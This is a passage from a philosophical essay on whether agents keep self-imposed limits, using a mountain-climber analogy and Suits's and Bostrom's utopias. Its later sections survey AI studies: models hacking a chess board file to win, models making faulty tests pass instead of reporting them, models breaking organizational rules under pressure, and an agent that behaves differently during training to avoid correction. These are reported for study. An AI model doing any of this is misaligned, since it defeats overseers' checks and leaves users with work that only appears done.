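A designer could give the painting machine a player's goal, so that it wanted to be the one that painted the car with a small brush. It would then have no reason to build a harder-working painter, but it might have a reason to stop the car's owner from painting the car first.

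### Is a rewritten climber the same player?

A successor is harder to classify than a pilot. Suppose the climber can rewrite herself as someone who is happy to fly. A personal rule forbids the new agent from flying if that agent is still her, but if it is someone else, it counts as another pilot. If an agent's identity depends on its values, the rewrite that removes the rule may also make the successor someone else, and the rule would then not forbid the flight she needed it to prevent.

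The answer also depends on what period the rule covers. *Personal and omnipersonal duties* (Parfit, 2016) distinguishes principles about a person's present act from principles about all her acts over her life. Suppose flying over a ridge today would cure the climber of a fear that will otherwise make her fly on ten later trips. A rule about her present act forbids today's flight, while a rule to fly as little as possible over her lifetime recommends it. The rule about her present act doesn't forbid the rewrite, because rewriting herself isn't flying, but the lifetime rule counts against it, provided the person who flies later is still her.

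Parfit prefers the lifetime view when serious harm is at stake. For a golfer, the relevant period is usually the round, so she can't make up for carrying the ball today by carrying it less often next year.

A climber who wants to have walked up herself can refuse the rewrite without deciding whether her successor would still be her. When she valued reaching the summit on foot at 10 and by air at 1, walking was worth 6 to her and the rewrite 0.99, assuming the successor was still her. If the successor is someone else, she never reaches the summit and the rewrite is worth 0, so she refuses either way.

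When someone offers to improve her, she does have to decide whether the successor would still be her. Suppose a rewrite would preserve her love of walking but give her better balance and judgment, raising her chance of succeeding on foot to 0.9. The rewrite is worth 9 if the successor is still her and 0 if it isn't. People seldom face this difficulty because they change slowly. A golfer who takes lessons all winter is clearly the same golfer in the spring.

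An agent that can copy itself has another way around the rule. In his 2016 post, Armstrong considers defining identity by the limits that gave humans a sense of it, such as having one body and no easy way to copy themselves, but he isn't sure the definition would hold once those limits were gone. Suppose ten copies of the climber set out on foot, each with an independent 0.6 chance of success. The chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4^10, or about 99.99%, which is higher than the helicopter's. If she counts any copy's arrival as her own, she has made reaching the summit almost certain without any copy flying. The rules of a game could prevent this by allowing each player only one entry.

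## Would the preference survive reflection on its point?

A climber who wants to have walked up a mountain can turn down a pilot, a pill and a team of copies, because none of them would give her what she wants. So far, nothing has made her ask why she wants it. Smith asked Jones that question about the race to C, and Jones could only say that he liked that sort of thing. If the climber asked herself the same question and found Jones's answer unsatisfying, she might lose her preference even if nobody offered to change it.

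### The fall of Utopia

Suits ends *The Grasshopper* with a whole society in this position. Machines in his Utopia respond to thoughts and do all the work. Erspamer and Ridge doubt that anyone there could play a game, but Suits's example assumes they can. As Kontos (1981) retells the story in *Homo Ludens*, one man gets bored after ten years of travel and lying in the sun, and takes up carpentry, although the machines supply houses instantly. Another takes up science, although the computers already hold every answer. He works like someone who does today's crossword knowing that the solution will appear tomorrow. The Grasshopper says that both men are playing games, as a golfer is.

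The Grasshopper's disciple Skepticus objects that not everyone is keen on games, and that people want their activities to have a purpose. This gives the Grasshopper a vision of Utopia's fall, in which its citizens conclude that if their lives are "merely games", they are hardly worth living, and gradually turn their games back into tasks that seem vital to human survival. The vision also explains his dream at the start of the book, in which everyone alive is playing an elaborate game while believing they are going about their ordinary affairs. Whenever he convinces someone that they are playing a game, that person ceases to exist.

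As an argument, the vision runs as follows:

1. In Utopia, machines meet every need, so nobody has to do anything useful.
2. Any effort that people still make there is a game.
3. Sooner or later, Utopians will recognize this.
4. Most people find life worth living only if they believe they are doing something useful.
5. People who recognize that everything they do is a game can't believe that they are doing something useful.
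6. So most Utopians will either stop finding life worth living or stop recognizing that they are playing games.

The argument depends on the fourth premise, which is a claim about what most people are like. A golfer never thought her round was useful, so she learns nothing when someone tells her it is a game. The carpenter also knew from the start that nobody needed his houses. His preference is at risk only if he really wanted to house people and carpentry was the closest he could get.

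Skepticus compares the Utopians to Alexander the Great, who supposedly despaired when he ran out of worlds to conquer. The Grasshopper answers that Alexander could have given everything back and started again, as chess players reset the board, and that he evidently cared more about the result than about conquering. Kontos objects that a second conquest could never mean what the first did, and says the same of Edmund Hillary's climb of Everest. That is true of a climber who wants to be first to the top, but someone who enjoys climbing can still enjoy doing it again.

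The argument threatens a whole life of games more than any single game. Nguyen's striving player has ordinary values in her outer layer, such as her health and her friendships, and these give her reasons to play. In Utopia, machines look after her health, and she has no work to rest from. Kontos complains that games fill the Utopians' time without giving it meaning, and that Suits has removed human company along with human quarrels. But Suits argues that once people are striving at something again, they can admire each other and share what they do, and his Grasshopper expects love and friendship to return.

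### Magnificent games

According to Research Outreach, the sport scholar Deborah Vossen reads this ending as a choice between oblivion and delusion. The Utopians either see that all their striving comes to nothing or convince themselves that their labor is necessary. Vossen looks for an alternative in Suits's later promise that Utopians will have "really magnificent games". She proposes that the goal of these games is "being-in-the-zone", a state of mind in which people contemplate things that are good in themselves, such as beauty, truth and love. Players try to overcome mental obstacles, including thoughts rooted in guilt, and to bring other people into the zone.

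Vossen's proposal contradicts the fifth premise, because a game that brings everyone into the zone is useful. But the obstacles then matter only as a way into the zone, and Suits's machines satisfy every need the moment it arises. If the machines could put everyone in the zone at once, Utopians would have no more use for the game than for a hand-built house. Vossen could reply that the zone is worth reaching only through effort. In that case effort is part of what is valuable, and may not need the zone to justify it.

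Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay*, asks what the magnificent games could be. Suits wrote that Utopians without games would die or go mad from boredom. Yorke doubts that boredom alone would drive people to suicide, but accepts that newcomers might go through a crisis. They could get over it by playing at their old jobs, which Suits called "occupational methadone". Later Utopians would need games designed for them, and here Yorke finds a dilemma:

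1. Utopian games are either much like ours or very different from them.
2. If they are much like ours, they will not hold the interest of people who have endless time and can look up anything.
3. If they are very different, we cannot know what playing them would be like.
4. We have no good reason to accept an unknowable way of life as the ideal.
5. So we have no good reason to accept that a life of games is the ideal.

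Yorke supports the second premise with the example of chess, which would be as trivial as tic-tac-toe for someone who could find the best move in every position. Utopians could make chess hard again by asking the machines to erase their memory of chess manuals, and they could make football harder by asking the machines to give them a limp. But Yorke points out that making these changes looks like harming oneself, which Suits's Utopia is supposed to rule out.

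Training can have a similar effect on the climber, without any machines. When her chance of succeeding on foot is 0.6, the ban on helicopters makes the climb a struggle. If she trains until her chance is 0.999, the climb is no longer a struggle, even if she keeps the ban. She then needs a harder mountain or a stricter rule if she wanted the struggle, but she can carry on as before if she wanted to reach the top on foot.

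The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) argues that Yorke demands too much of a game. A game may entertain people for years before it bores them, and then they can start another. A machine may also solve a game in a way that no human player could follow. As for the third premise, very rich people already live with almost no material scarcity, so a life without scarcity isn't completely foreign to us.

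In *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, Rust (2024) answers both halves of the dilemma with what Suits called open games. An open game has no winning position that ends it, and the players try to keep it going, as children do in make-believe. Rust argues that we can understand Utopian games because we already play open ones, and that such games could hold the interest of people who never die. Rust is partly replying to Steffen Borge, who grants that we can understand these games but thinks they would not "grab our minds and imagination".

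Open games may well solve boredom, but they don't help people who need to be useful, because making a game endless doesn't make it any more useful. Borge (2019) argues in *Suits’ Utopia and Human Sports* that Suits's thought experiment is irrelevant to understanding the sports people actually play. If so, the Utopians' despair is weak evidence that a golfer who thinks hard about golf will give it up.

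### Installing the satisfaction

Kontos noticed that Suits's Utopians get everything they want but still want the same things as before. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape human nature itself, including what they want.

In such a world, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes it, people could give themselves any feeling they liked. A walk in the woods might combine a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. They could also install the feeling that life is full of meaning. The despairing carpenter would then have several remedies:

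- He could make himself believe that people need his houses, which is false.
- He could give himself the feeling that his work matters, without changing any of his beliefs about houses.
- He could remove his wish to be useful, after which the machines would no longer trouble him.

Only the first of these is a delusion in Vossen's sense. The last makes the fourth premise of Suits's argument false of the carpenter, so the argument does not apply.

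An agent that wants only the satisfaction has no reason to keep the obstacle if it can get the satisfaction directly. This was already true of the climber who could get the feeling of a struggle from a pill. Bostrom's technology extends the problem to people who climb to feel that their lives have a point, or to stay interested in something. Bostrom suggests that someone who had exhausted all possible art could change what she finds interesting, so that she noticed ever finer differences. A climber could make the same change and stay interested in her local hill without needing another mountain.

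### Installing the love of obstacles

An agent that can change its own desires could also give itself a love of obstacles. Suppose a traveler who has no feelings about mountains can choose to love one of three things: walking to the summit, flying there, or sitting in her tent.

If she chooses by how satisfied she will be, she should learn to love her tent, the only one of the three she is sure to achieve. The hedonistic climber preferred her tent for the same reason. So someone seeking satisfaction would not teach herself to love obstacles unless she had another reason to, such as thinking that difficult things are worth doing. But she already has that preference, and she can question it on reflection just like the wish to walk.

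Waiting to see whether she approves of the change won't help either. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems affect people's preferences, counts a course of events as reflectively endorsed to the extent that a person still supports it when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end. The result therefore depends on when someone asks her. All three of the traveler's possible loves could do equally well on this test, because she would look back with approval whichever one she ended up with.

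An installed love isn't necessarily worthless. Many climbers got their love of climbing from a friend or a childhood holiday, without deciding to have it. If the traveler comes to value having walked up as more than a remedy for boredom, she has the same reason as any other climber to refuse to have that preference rewritten. If she still treats it only as a remedy, she would give up climbing as soon as she found a better one, much as Millgram's car salesman stopped acting on his taste for moon-roofs once he no longer needed it for his job.

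### Reasons to keep the obstacle

The most direct reply is that the climber values climbing, not the feeling it gives her. An article in the New Statesman (2019) places the value of games in pursuing a goal rather than reaching it, and describes Utopians who go back to bricklaying because it takes skill. Bostrom calls tasks and challenges designed to engage people whose efforts nobody needs "artificial purpose". The Astral Codex Ten review gives the example of Everest, saying that people can already hire a helicopter to the summit and that everyone regards this as cheating. Helicopters can barely reach the top of Everest, but the comparison works for lower mountains, where the easy way up hasn't made climbing pointless for people who want to climb.

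But sport may need more than a ban on easy means. The reviewer imagines a weightlifter whose genes and training are so well understood that a computer can predict exactly how much he will lift in a year. He might still enjoy lifting, but a contest whose winner everyone knows in advance would lose much of its appeal. Someone who valued the uncertainty would have to give up the forecasts as well as the easy means.

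Someone may also ask the climber what makes climbing good. On a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which people in Bostrom's world can no longer do. Bostrom replies that it may be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, thinks Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which Utopian lives are meaningful, but hasn't defended it against its rivals. The dispute matters to the climber if she wants her climbs to make her life meaningful, but she can ignore it if she simply wants to climb.

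Another reply is that other people can give the climb a purpose. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone pledges to be sad unless another person climbs Everest. The climber then makes a real difference by climbing, and the pledger makes one by giving the climber something to do. The reviewer finds this gimmicky, and it is also fragile. The pledge has to require climbing on foot, or the climber could take a helicopter. And since people in this world can edit their feelings, the pledger could cheer up at any time, and the climb would no longer help anyone.

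Purposes of this kind last longer when they are harder to cancel. The reviewer suggests the example of a dead grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Machines can't remember her on her grandchildren's behalf, and she can't release them from her wish. A team's purpose is somewhere in between. Four friends who have planned a climb together give each other a reason to turn up, and one of them changing their mind wouldn't remove it. This also answers part of Kontos's complaint, since Suits's bored Utopians start by working alone.

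The climber could instead remove the easy option. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where Utopia is suspended, so that someone who falls into a crevasse can't call on the machines for rescue. The reviewer asks what should happen if she lies there dying and shouts that she regrets her choice. She could arrange a safe word beforehand, but that would remove the real risk of death she may have wanted. Without one, she can't escape even if she has concluded, calmly and for good reasons, that the climb was pointless. Like Ulysses's rope, the barrier holds her to her plan whether she has given in to temptation or learned something, so her staying doesn't show that she still wants to be there.

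The reviewer takes this idea further and imagines people who leave Utopia to farm by hand, going hungry if the corn fails, or who erase their memories and live as Napoleon for a century. All of them would face obstacles, but those who forgot that they could have stayed in Utopia would still do things the hard way without preferring to. They would be like the farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. Their condition is close to the delusion that ends Suits's Utopia, except that they chose it.

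### Stepping back

An agent may also come to question its goals during ordinary planning. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe an agent's plans as a stack, with its broadest aims at the top and its most specific strategies at the bottom. When a strategy isn't working, the agent does what they call *stepping back*. It removes items from the bottom until it reaches an aim it still accepts, then plans again from there.

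Lucassen and colleagues also propose a test for when an agent should step back. For each item on the stack, the agent considers what it would do next if it planned afresh from that item, using everything it now knows. If this differs from what it is doing, it should step back. If it steps back sooner, it wastes time working out the same plan again, and if it waits longer, it wastes time on a plan it will drop. They don't expect real systems to check every level before every action, which would be slow, but they expect more capable systems to come closer to doing so.

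The test also applies to high-level aims. Suppose an AI system does what its developers want only because it has never examined a high-level aim that it would abandon if it did. Planning again from that level would change what it does next, so by this test it should step back, and it would then stop doing what its developers want. Lucassen and colleagues identify two risk factors: the habit of stepping back in this way, and high-level preferences that the agent would change if it examined them.

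Two climbers taking the same ridge up a mountain may have different ultimate goals. One wants an absorbing struggle and has chosen to climb this mountain on foot to get it. The other's ultimate goal is to walk up this mountain.

| What she learns | The climber who wants a struggle | The climber who values walking up |
|---|---|---|
| The ridge is icy | Takes another path | Takes another path |
| A helicopter has a free seat | Keeps walking, because flying is no struggle | Keeps walking |
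| The climb has become easy for her | Looks for something harder | Keeps walking |
| Chess would absorb her more | Plays chess | Keeps walking |

The first climber accepted the ban on flying for the sake of an activity, and the activity for the sake of the struggle. If the activity turned out to be a poor way to get the struggle, this climber would drop the ban along with the activity. The second climber's restriction isn't a means to a further goal, so it can't fail as a means. A carpenter who builds in order to be useful differs in the same way from one who just wants to build.

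The first climber will turn down the helicopter in the table only if she plans with her whole stack in view. If "reach the summit" were a separate item between the struggle and the ridge, and she planned from that item alone, she would take the helicopter. In Lucassen and colleagues' procedure, the agent keeps every higher aim in view when it replans, so she would remember that she wanted the summit for the sake of the struggle. A system that gave each subgoal to a separate planner, without passing along the subgoal's purpose, would take the helicopter.

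A preference at the top of the stack can still conflict with others. Suppose the second climber would rather walk up than fly, and would rather fly than stay at home, but her knees hurt, so she would also rather stay at home than walk up. These preferences run in a circle. If she breaks the circle by reversing one of the three at random, there is a one in three chance that she reverses her preference for walking over flying. She is more likely to keep that preference if it is the strongest of the three. If she did give it up, it would be because it conflicted with something else she wanted, not because walking had failed to serve a purpose.

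### Tests on language models

Lucassen and colleagues looked for their two risk factors in language models of the time. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solved quadratic equations by trying factoring first and switching to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers interrupted the solutions at intervals to ask each model whether it should switch methods, then compared its answers with when it actually switched. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it did so, roughly as the theory predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

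This result is fragile. Different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that don't factor, but one of their printed examples, 2*x*² − 32*x* + 78 = 0, can be factored. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly found its roots, 13 and 3, by factoring, and then recommended trying a different approach.

A second experiment tested whether models could adapt to new information by having them choose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the models reliably settled on the best lever, and the three versions of GPT-4 had no consistent ranking.

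The third experiment is the closest to a test of reflection. Lucassen and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of cards in Dominion, a deck-building card game, and looked for circular preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether to remove the ones it had, GPT-4 always agreed, under all six wordings of the question, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. The researchers conclude that more advanced models may be more likely to abandon unstable preferences once they examine them.

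But a Dominion player wants cards in order to win, so circular preferences among cards are a mistake about means, like the first climber's choice of a mountain that no longer absorbs her. GPT-4's willingness to correct them is weak evidence about whether a model would give up something it valued for its own sake. These models are also all several generations old.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measures the structure of more recent frontier models' moral verdicts in three scenarios, including how stable the verdicts are and whether the models respond more strongly when more is at stake. No model met all four of its conditions in every scenario. Scores for single scenarios ran from 0.19 to 1.00, and the same model could score at the top in one and near the bottom in another. The study didn't have models re-examine their goals, but its results suggest caution in generalizing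 from one setting, since a model that kept to a self-imposed rule in a card game might drop it in a mountain-climbing scenario.

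## What happens to self-imposed limits under training and competition?

An agent can also lose a preference without examining it. Trainers may reward a climber for every summit, however she reaches it. She may have to compete with climbers who fly to the top. Or she may join a club that publishes how many summits each member has reached, and slowly start to care about the number. To tell these pressures apart, we can ask what she would do once they stopped.

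| Pressure | What it changes | What she does once it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards results | Her conduct, and usually the preference behind it | Keeps flying |
| Rivals who accept no limit | Her conduct if she gives in, or who is left in the contest if she doesn't | Walks |
| A score that stands in for what she wanted | Her preference | Keeps collecting summits |

### Training that rewards results

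Suppose a climber at first flies to the summit on 1% of her trips and walks on the rest. After each round of training, her trainers adjust her, without asking her, so that she chooses flying or walking in proportion to how often each got her to the summit in that round. Flying works 99% of the time and walking 60%, so every round multiplies the odds that she flies by 0.99/0.6, or 1.65. She flies on about 60% of trips after ten rounds and on more than 99% after twenty, although she would have refused a pill that had the same effect.

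Her restriction could survive in a few ways. If she never flies, there are no successful flights to reinforce. If the trainers count only summits reached on foot, training doesn't push her to fly. And a climber who understood the process might fly during training to avoid further correction, then go back to walking. In general, though, a control that restricts a system also rules out some of its highest-scoring plans, so *Take Goodhart Seriously* predicts that strong optimization will favor ways around it.

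### Language models asked to keep a balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would keep to a limit when the task rewarded them for doing so. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps each. In one simulation, the model harvested a resource that grew back. In two others, it had to keep one or two randomly fluctuating quantities near a target. In the last, it divided up to ten units per step between two stocks, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. At every step, the model saw the whole history and a separate score for each objective, and answered with one or two numbers.

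Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often succeeded for a while and then drove one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its additions to the second quantity, whose target was 100. By step 99, it was adding 325 units even though the quantity was already more than 10,000 above the target. Under the simulation's formulas, it gained 325 points for consumption at that step and lost more than 100,000 for overshooting. In a run of the last simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same stock from step 11 on. At its final step, it gained less than one point and lost 460 for the imbalance.

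Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures resemble those of runaway optimizers. But both models were losing heavily on the score they were given, so neither was maximizing it. The paper also considers whether the models had begun to copy their own recent answers. This explanation fits the second run well, and it could explain the first too, because GPT-4o mini's additions (15, 20, 25, 30, 35) formed a series that is easy to continue.

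Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but that a model that had flipped usually didn't recover. A hint about the need for balance helped but didn't prevent every failure. They give no overall failure rate because averages would hide that the failures began at different steps and affected different objectives. The experiment shows that a model can stop keeping a limit even when nothing rewards it for doing so. It doesn't show training wearing away a limit, because nobody was training the models during these runs.

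### Models told to win at chess

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The models could edit the file that stored the board position. Without any suggestion that they should cheat, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, and o1-preview won by cheating in 6% of its games. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to cheat only when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

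In Suits's terms, a model that rewrites the file achieves the prelusory goal, a position in which the opponent is beaten, without winning at chess. It's less clear that the model had ever agreed to play chess, because the instructions asked for a win without forbidding file edits, and an honest win was practically impossible. A newer test, *CheatBench* (2026), includes thirty chess puzzles in which White has a winning position, and the model can reset the game and try again. A model that cheats there, by asking an engine for moves or editing the game files, passes up a win that it could, at least in principle, have achieved with legal moves.

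### Breaking stated rules in 2026

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison. In it, 44 model versions attempted the same 20 small programming tasks under three conditions, for a total of 2,640 attempts. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, one function had to recognize palindromes, but a test required the answer "no" for "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions said that the work would be accepted only if every test passed, and that the model must not change the test file.

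The honest response would be to write a correct function, leave the faulty test failing and report the problem. In 64% of attempts, the model made the faulty test pass instead. Telling the model that it had already failed three times, or that failing agents would be shut down, had little effect on this rate, but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Released | Attempts in which it cheated |
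|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 90% |

Ozer and colleagues checked whether the models that cheated had misunderstood the task. In 99% of the attempts that involved cheating, the code passed the four sound tests, so the models knew what the function was supposed to do.

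The models' instructions did conflict, however. A model that wrote a special case for the Panama phrase broke the specification to meet the demand that every test pass. The instructions plainly prohibited only one act, changing the test file, and models did this in only 8 of 2,640 attempts. Ozer and colleagues roughly estimate that half of the reports on cheating attempts mentioned the faulty test. Someone who resolves contradictory orders the wrong way and says so isn't much like a card cheat. But unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because every model received the same ones and some never cheated.

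A clear prohibition seems to help. In July 2026, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, on office tasks in which one tool was forbidden. Neither used the tool in any of 840 runs. Sol, which had made the faulty test pass 97% of the time in the programming study, accounted for 336 of those runs. In 30 runs, the model was told while an item was still unfinished that using the tool would count, and it still set the item aside.

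Knowing a rule isn't always enough to make a model follow it, though. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 97 scenarios set in invented organizations, where the task couldn't be completed without breaking a rule. In one scenario, the finance procedure required two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool showed that one was missing. The models broke the rule 4.7% of the time when the user stated it, and 32.2% of the time when it appeared only in an internal document.

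Lee and colleagues then pressured the models to finish, telling them to see the task through and sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped. Violations rose to 8.5% for rules from the user and 43.6% for rules in documents. Almost all the document violations under pressure came after the rule had appeared on the model's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the model had written the rule down before acting. Its usual reason for going ahead was that the user wanted the task done. The models themselves hadn't changed, so the pressure affected only their conduct. The effect varied widely between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%.

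A model that keeps every rule in one setting may break some in another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both had a perfect record in the programming study, but both broke rules in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which found violations in 40% of 2,304 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the best four models, which broke rules in 22 to 24% of their runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 29%. Ozer and colleagues warn that newer models may recognize when they are being tested.

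These experiments don't show whether the models lack the lusory attitude, because the models aren't given a game to play. The two-signature rule exists to protect the company's money, not to make an activity possible, so a model that obeys it is more like Suits's man of principle than a player. The failures are better evidence of how models rank conflicting demands. A test for the lusory attitude would have to let a model choose a restriction for the sake of an activity, and then show it an easier way to get the result.

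### Can an optimizer hold a limit as more than a weight?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that better training can't solve this problem. The argument concerns language models trained on human feedback:

1. To be governed by a norm, a system must treat some acts as ruled out, whatever it would gain from them, and must stop when it is about to commit one.
2. Training on human feedback combines accuracy, safety, politeness and everything else into a single reward.
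3. On a single scale, enough of one value can outweigh any amount of another. If accuracy adds 100 to the reward, the system will sacrifice it for 101 units of user satisfaction.
4. The trained system always produces whatever scores highest, and nothing outside that process can stop it.
5. So it can hold a limit only as a weight, which a large enough reward will overcome.

Sarma responds to several proposals for avoiding this conclusion. Sarma argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests only adds a heavy penalty, which a cleverly worded request can lead the model to outweigh. Constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from written principles, still turns those principles into a reward. A third proposal ranks values in strict order, so that the system considers the second only once it has satisfied the first. Sarma replies that someone has to decide how much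 of the first value is enough, and that the system can trade away anything beyond that amount.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it confuses what training rewards with what the trained system does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons the two can differ: the model may be unable to represent the best behavior, its training data are limited, and the search for better settings stops early. A model trained on a single reward therefore needn't compare its options by that reward when it acts. It may simply have learned never to do certain things, though experiments are needed to tell whether it has.

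Sarma's reply about strict ordering also fails for some rules. The climber fully satisfies a rule against flying on every trip she makes on foot, so she never reaches a point where she has walked enough and can start to fly. Sarma could answer that real choices involve risk. The climber could sell her maps only if her rule allowed a small chance of causing a flight, and allowing any chance means trading the rule off against other goals. This answer works well for rules that cover everything she causes, but much less well for a rule against boarding a helicopter.

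A limit can also be part of what counts as success. The purist golfer sees no value in getting the ball into the hole by carrying it, so no gain in accuracy will persuade her to pick it up. A large bribe might, if she also wants money, but that doesn't make her any less of a golfer. Players leave a game when there is a fire alarm, and Suits's racing driver is repugnant because he won't let anything outweigh the race. A preference for inefficient means can therefore last even if other goals could outweigh it, as long as the temptations that normally arise are too small to do so.

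*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests how such weights behave. Twelve language models had to choose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800, but a regulation required a certified supplier, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200. When the regulation was a plain command, ten of the models complied every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 48%, while five models still always complied.

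A fine is one more reason not to break the rule, so a model that was already weighing the pros and cons of breaking it should have complied at least as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash complied less often, as if it had treated the rule as a prohibition until the fine put a price on breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Sarma could say that mentioning the fine changed the weights. But if any choice of words can change the weights, they can be made to fit every result afterwards and can't be used to predict any. The utility function that Shah's recipe produces for a twitching robot has the same problem.

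None of this shows that a current model holds any limit absolutely. When Okamoto and colleagues also had managers and employees press the models to ignore the regulation, compliance dropped sharply. This result agrees with Sarma's conclusion, but it is a finding about these models and does not follow from the mathematics of training.

### Rivals who accept no limit

A rival can turn a self-imposed restriction into a disadvantage even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two equally fast swimmers each value winning at 10 and swimming in an ordinary textile suit at 2. A faster suit would give either of them a 90% chance of winning if the other didn't wear one.

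| What they wear | Value to the first swimmer | Value to the second swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Both wear textile | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Only the first wears the fast suit | 9 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Both wear the fast suit | 5 | 5 |

Each swimmer gains 2 by switching to the fast suit, whatever the other does. So each ends up with 5 when they could have had 7, although both would still rather swim in textile. A rule that binds them both gets each back to 7 without changing what either swimmer wants.

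Competitive swimming went through something like this in 2008 and 2009, when manufacturers introduced suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane. Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome. Paul Biedermann, wearing one of the newest suits, beat Michael Phelps there in the 200-meter freestyle, and Phelps's coach threatened to keep Phelps out of international meets until the suits were gone. FINA, then the sport's world governing body, allowed only textile suits from January 2010, limiting them to waist to knee for men and shoulders to knee for women, but it let the old records stand.

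The ban was unusually easy to enforce, because officials can approve suits in advance and see what each swimmer wears on the starting block. A swimmer who keeps to the rule can therefore be fairly sure that the others do too, and can swim the kind of race she wants without giving up her chance of winning. A company that would lose customers by making its AI systems optimize less hard is in a similar position, and researchers at Google DeepMind already doubt that some such limits are worthwhile. Such a company might accept a limit it would never adopt alone if it could check that its competitors had adopted it too.

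Mountaineers have no such governing body, as a dispute over xenon in 2025 showed. In May, four British former special forces soldiers reached the top of Everest less than five days after leaving London. Climbers usually spend weeks getting used to the altitude. The men had slept in low-oxygen tents at home for weeks and inhaled xenon gas at a clinic in Germany, hoping it would help their bodies adapt. They also used bottled oxygen on the mountain, as most Everest climbers do.

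The medical commission of the UIAA, the international climbing federation, had warned in January that there was no good evidence that xenon improves performance in the mountains, and that misusing it could be dangerous. The World Anti-Doping Agency has banned xenon since 2014, but climbing Everest isn't a competition under the agency's rules. Nepal's tourism department opened an inquiry, and its director said using the gas was against climbing ethics. The organizer, Lukas Furtenbach, replied that shorter expeditions are safer and leave less waste.

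Xenon may not have been a more efficient means, since the men's tents and oxygen could explain their speed. But people also disagreed about which restrictions belong to climbing Everest. Swimming had a governing body that could settle such a question for everyone, whereas climbers who accept bottled oxygen and reject xenon can appeal only to custom.

Climbers also need a common rule less than swimmers do. If someone reaches the summit in five days, another climber can still choose to take six weeks, and her climb is no worse for it. But a swimmer in a textile suit loses the race to one in polyurethane. The more a player's goal depends on beating rivals, the more pressure she faces to give up a restriction. A climber who wants to hold the record, or to keep a sponsor who pays for speed, faces the same pressure as the swimmer.

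### When the score takes over

A climber who gives up walking to keep up with her rivals still wants to walk. Nguyen's value capture would change what she wants, by replacing her richer values with a simple score. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier, and a year later is walking on a sore ankle to reach ten thousand steps.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores can be so enjoyable in games and so deadening in schools and workplaces. Part of the answer is that a player can stop caring about the score when the game ends, and can choose another game if this one was dull. An employee can't do the same with a performance rating, which affects her pay and which an institution chose because it was easy to collect and compare.

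Suppose the climber's club ranks its members by the number of summits they reach, by any route, and she starts flying now and then to keep her place. If she went back to walking once the club stopped publishing the list, the ranking had changed only her conduct. If she kept flying and counting summits on her own, it had changed what she values. The argument for goal preservation does little to rule out this second outcome. She would refuse a direct change to her values that made her care about the count, but she never faces that choice. She makes a series of small choices, each sensible by her values at the time.

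Scores can also support restrictions. If a list counted only summits reached on foot, a member who had never cared how she reached the top could come to prefer walking. But she would keep the restriction for the sake of the count, and would have no reason to walk up a mountain that the list left out.

### Who remains

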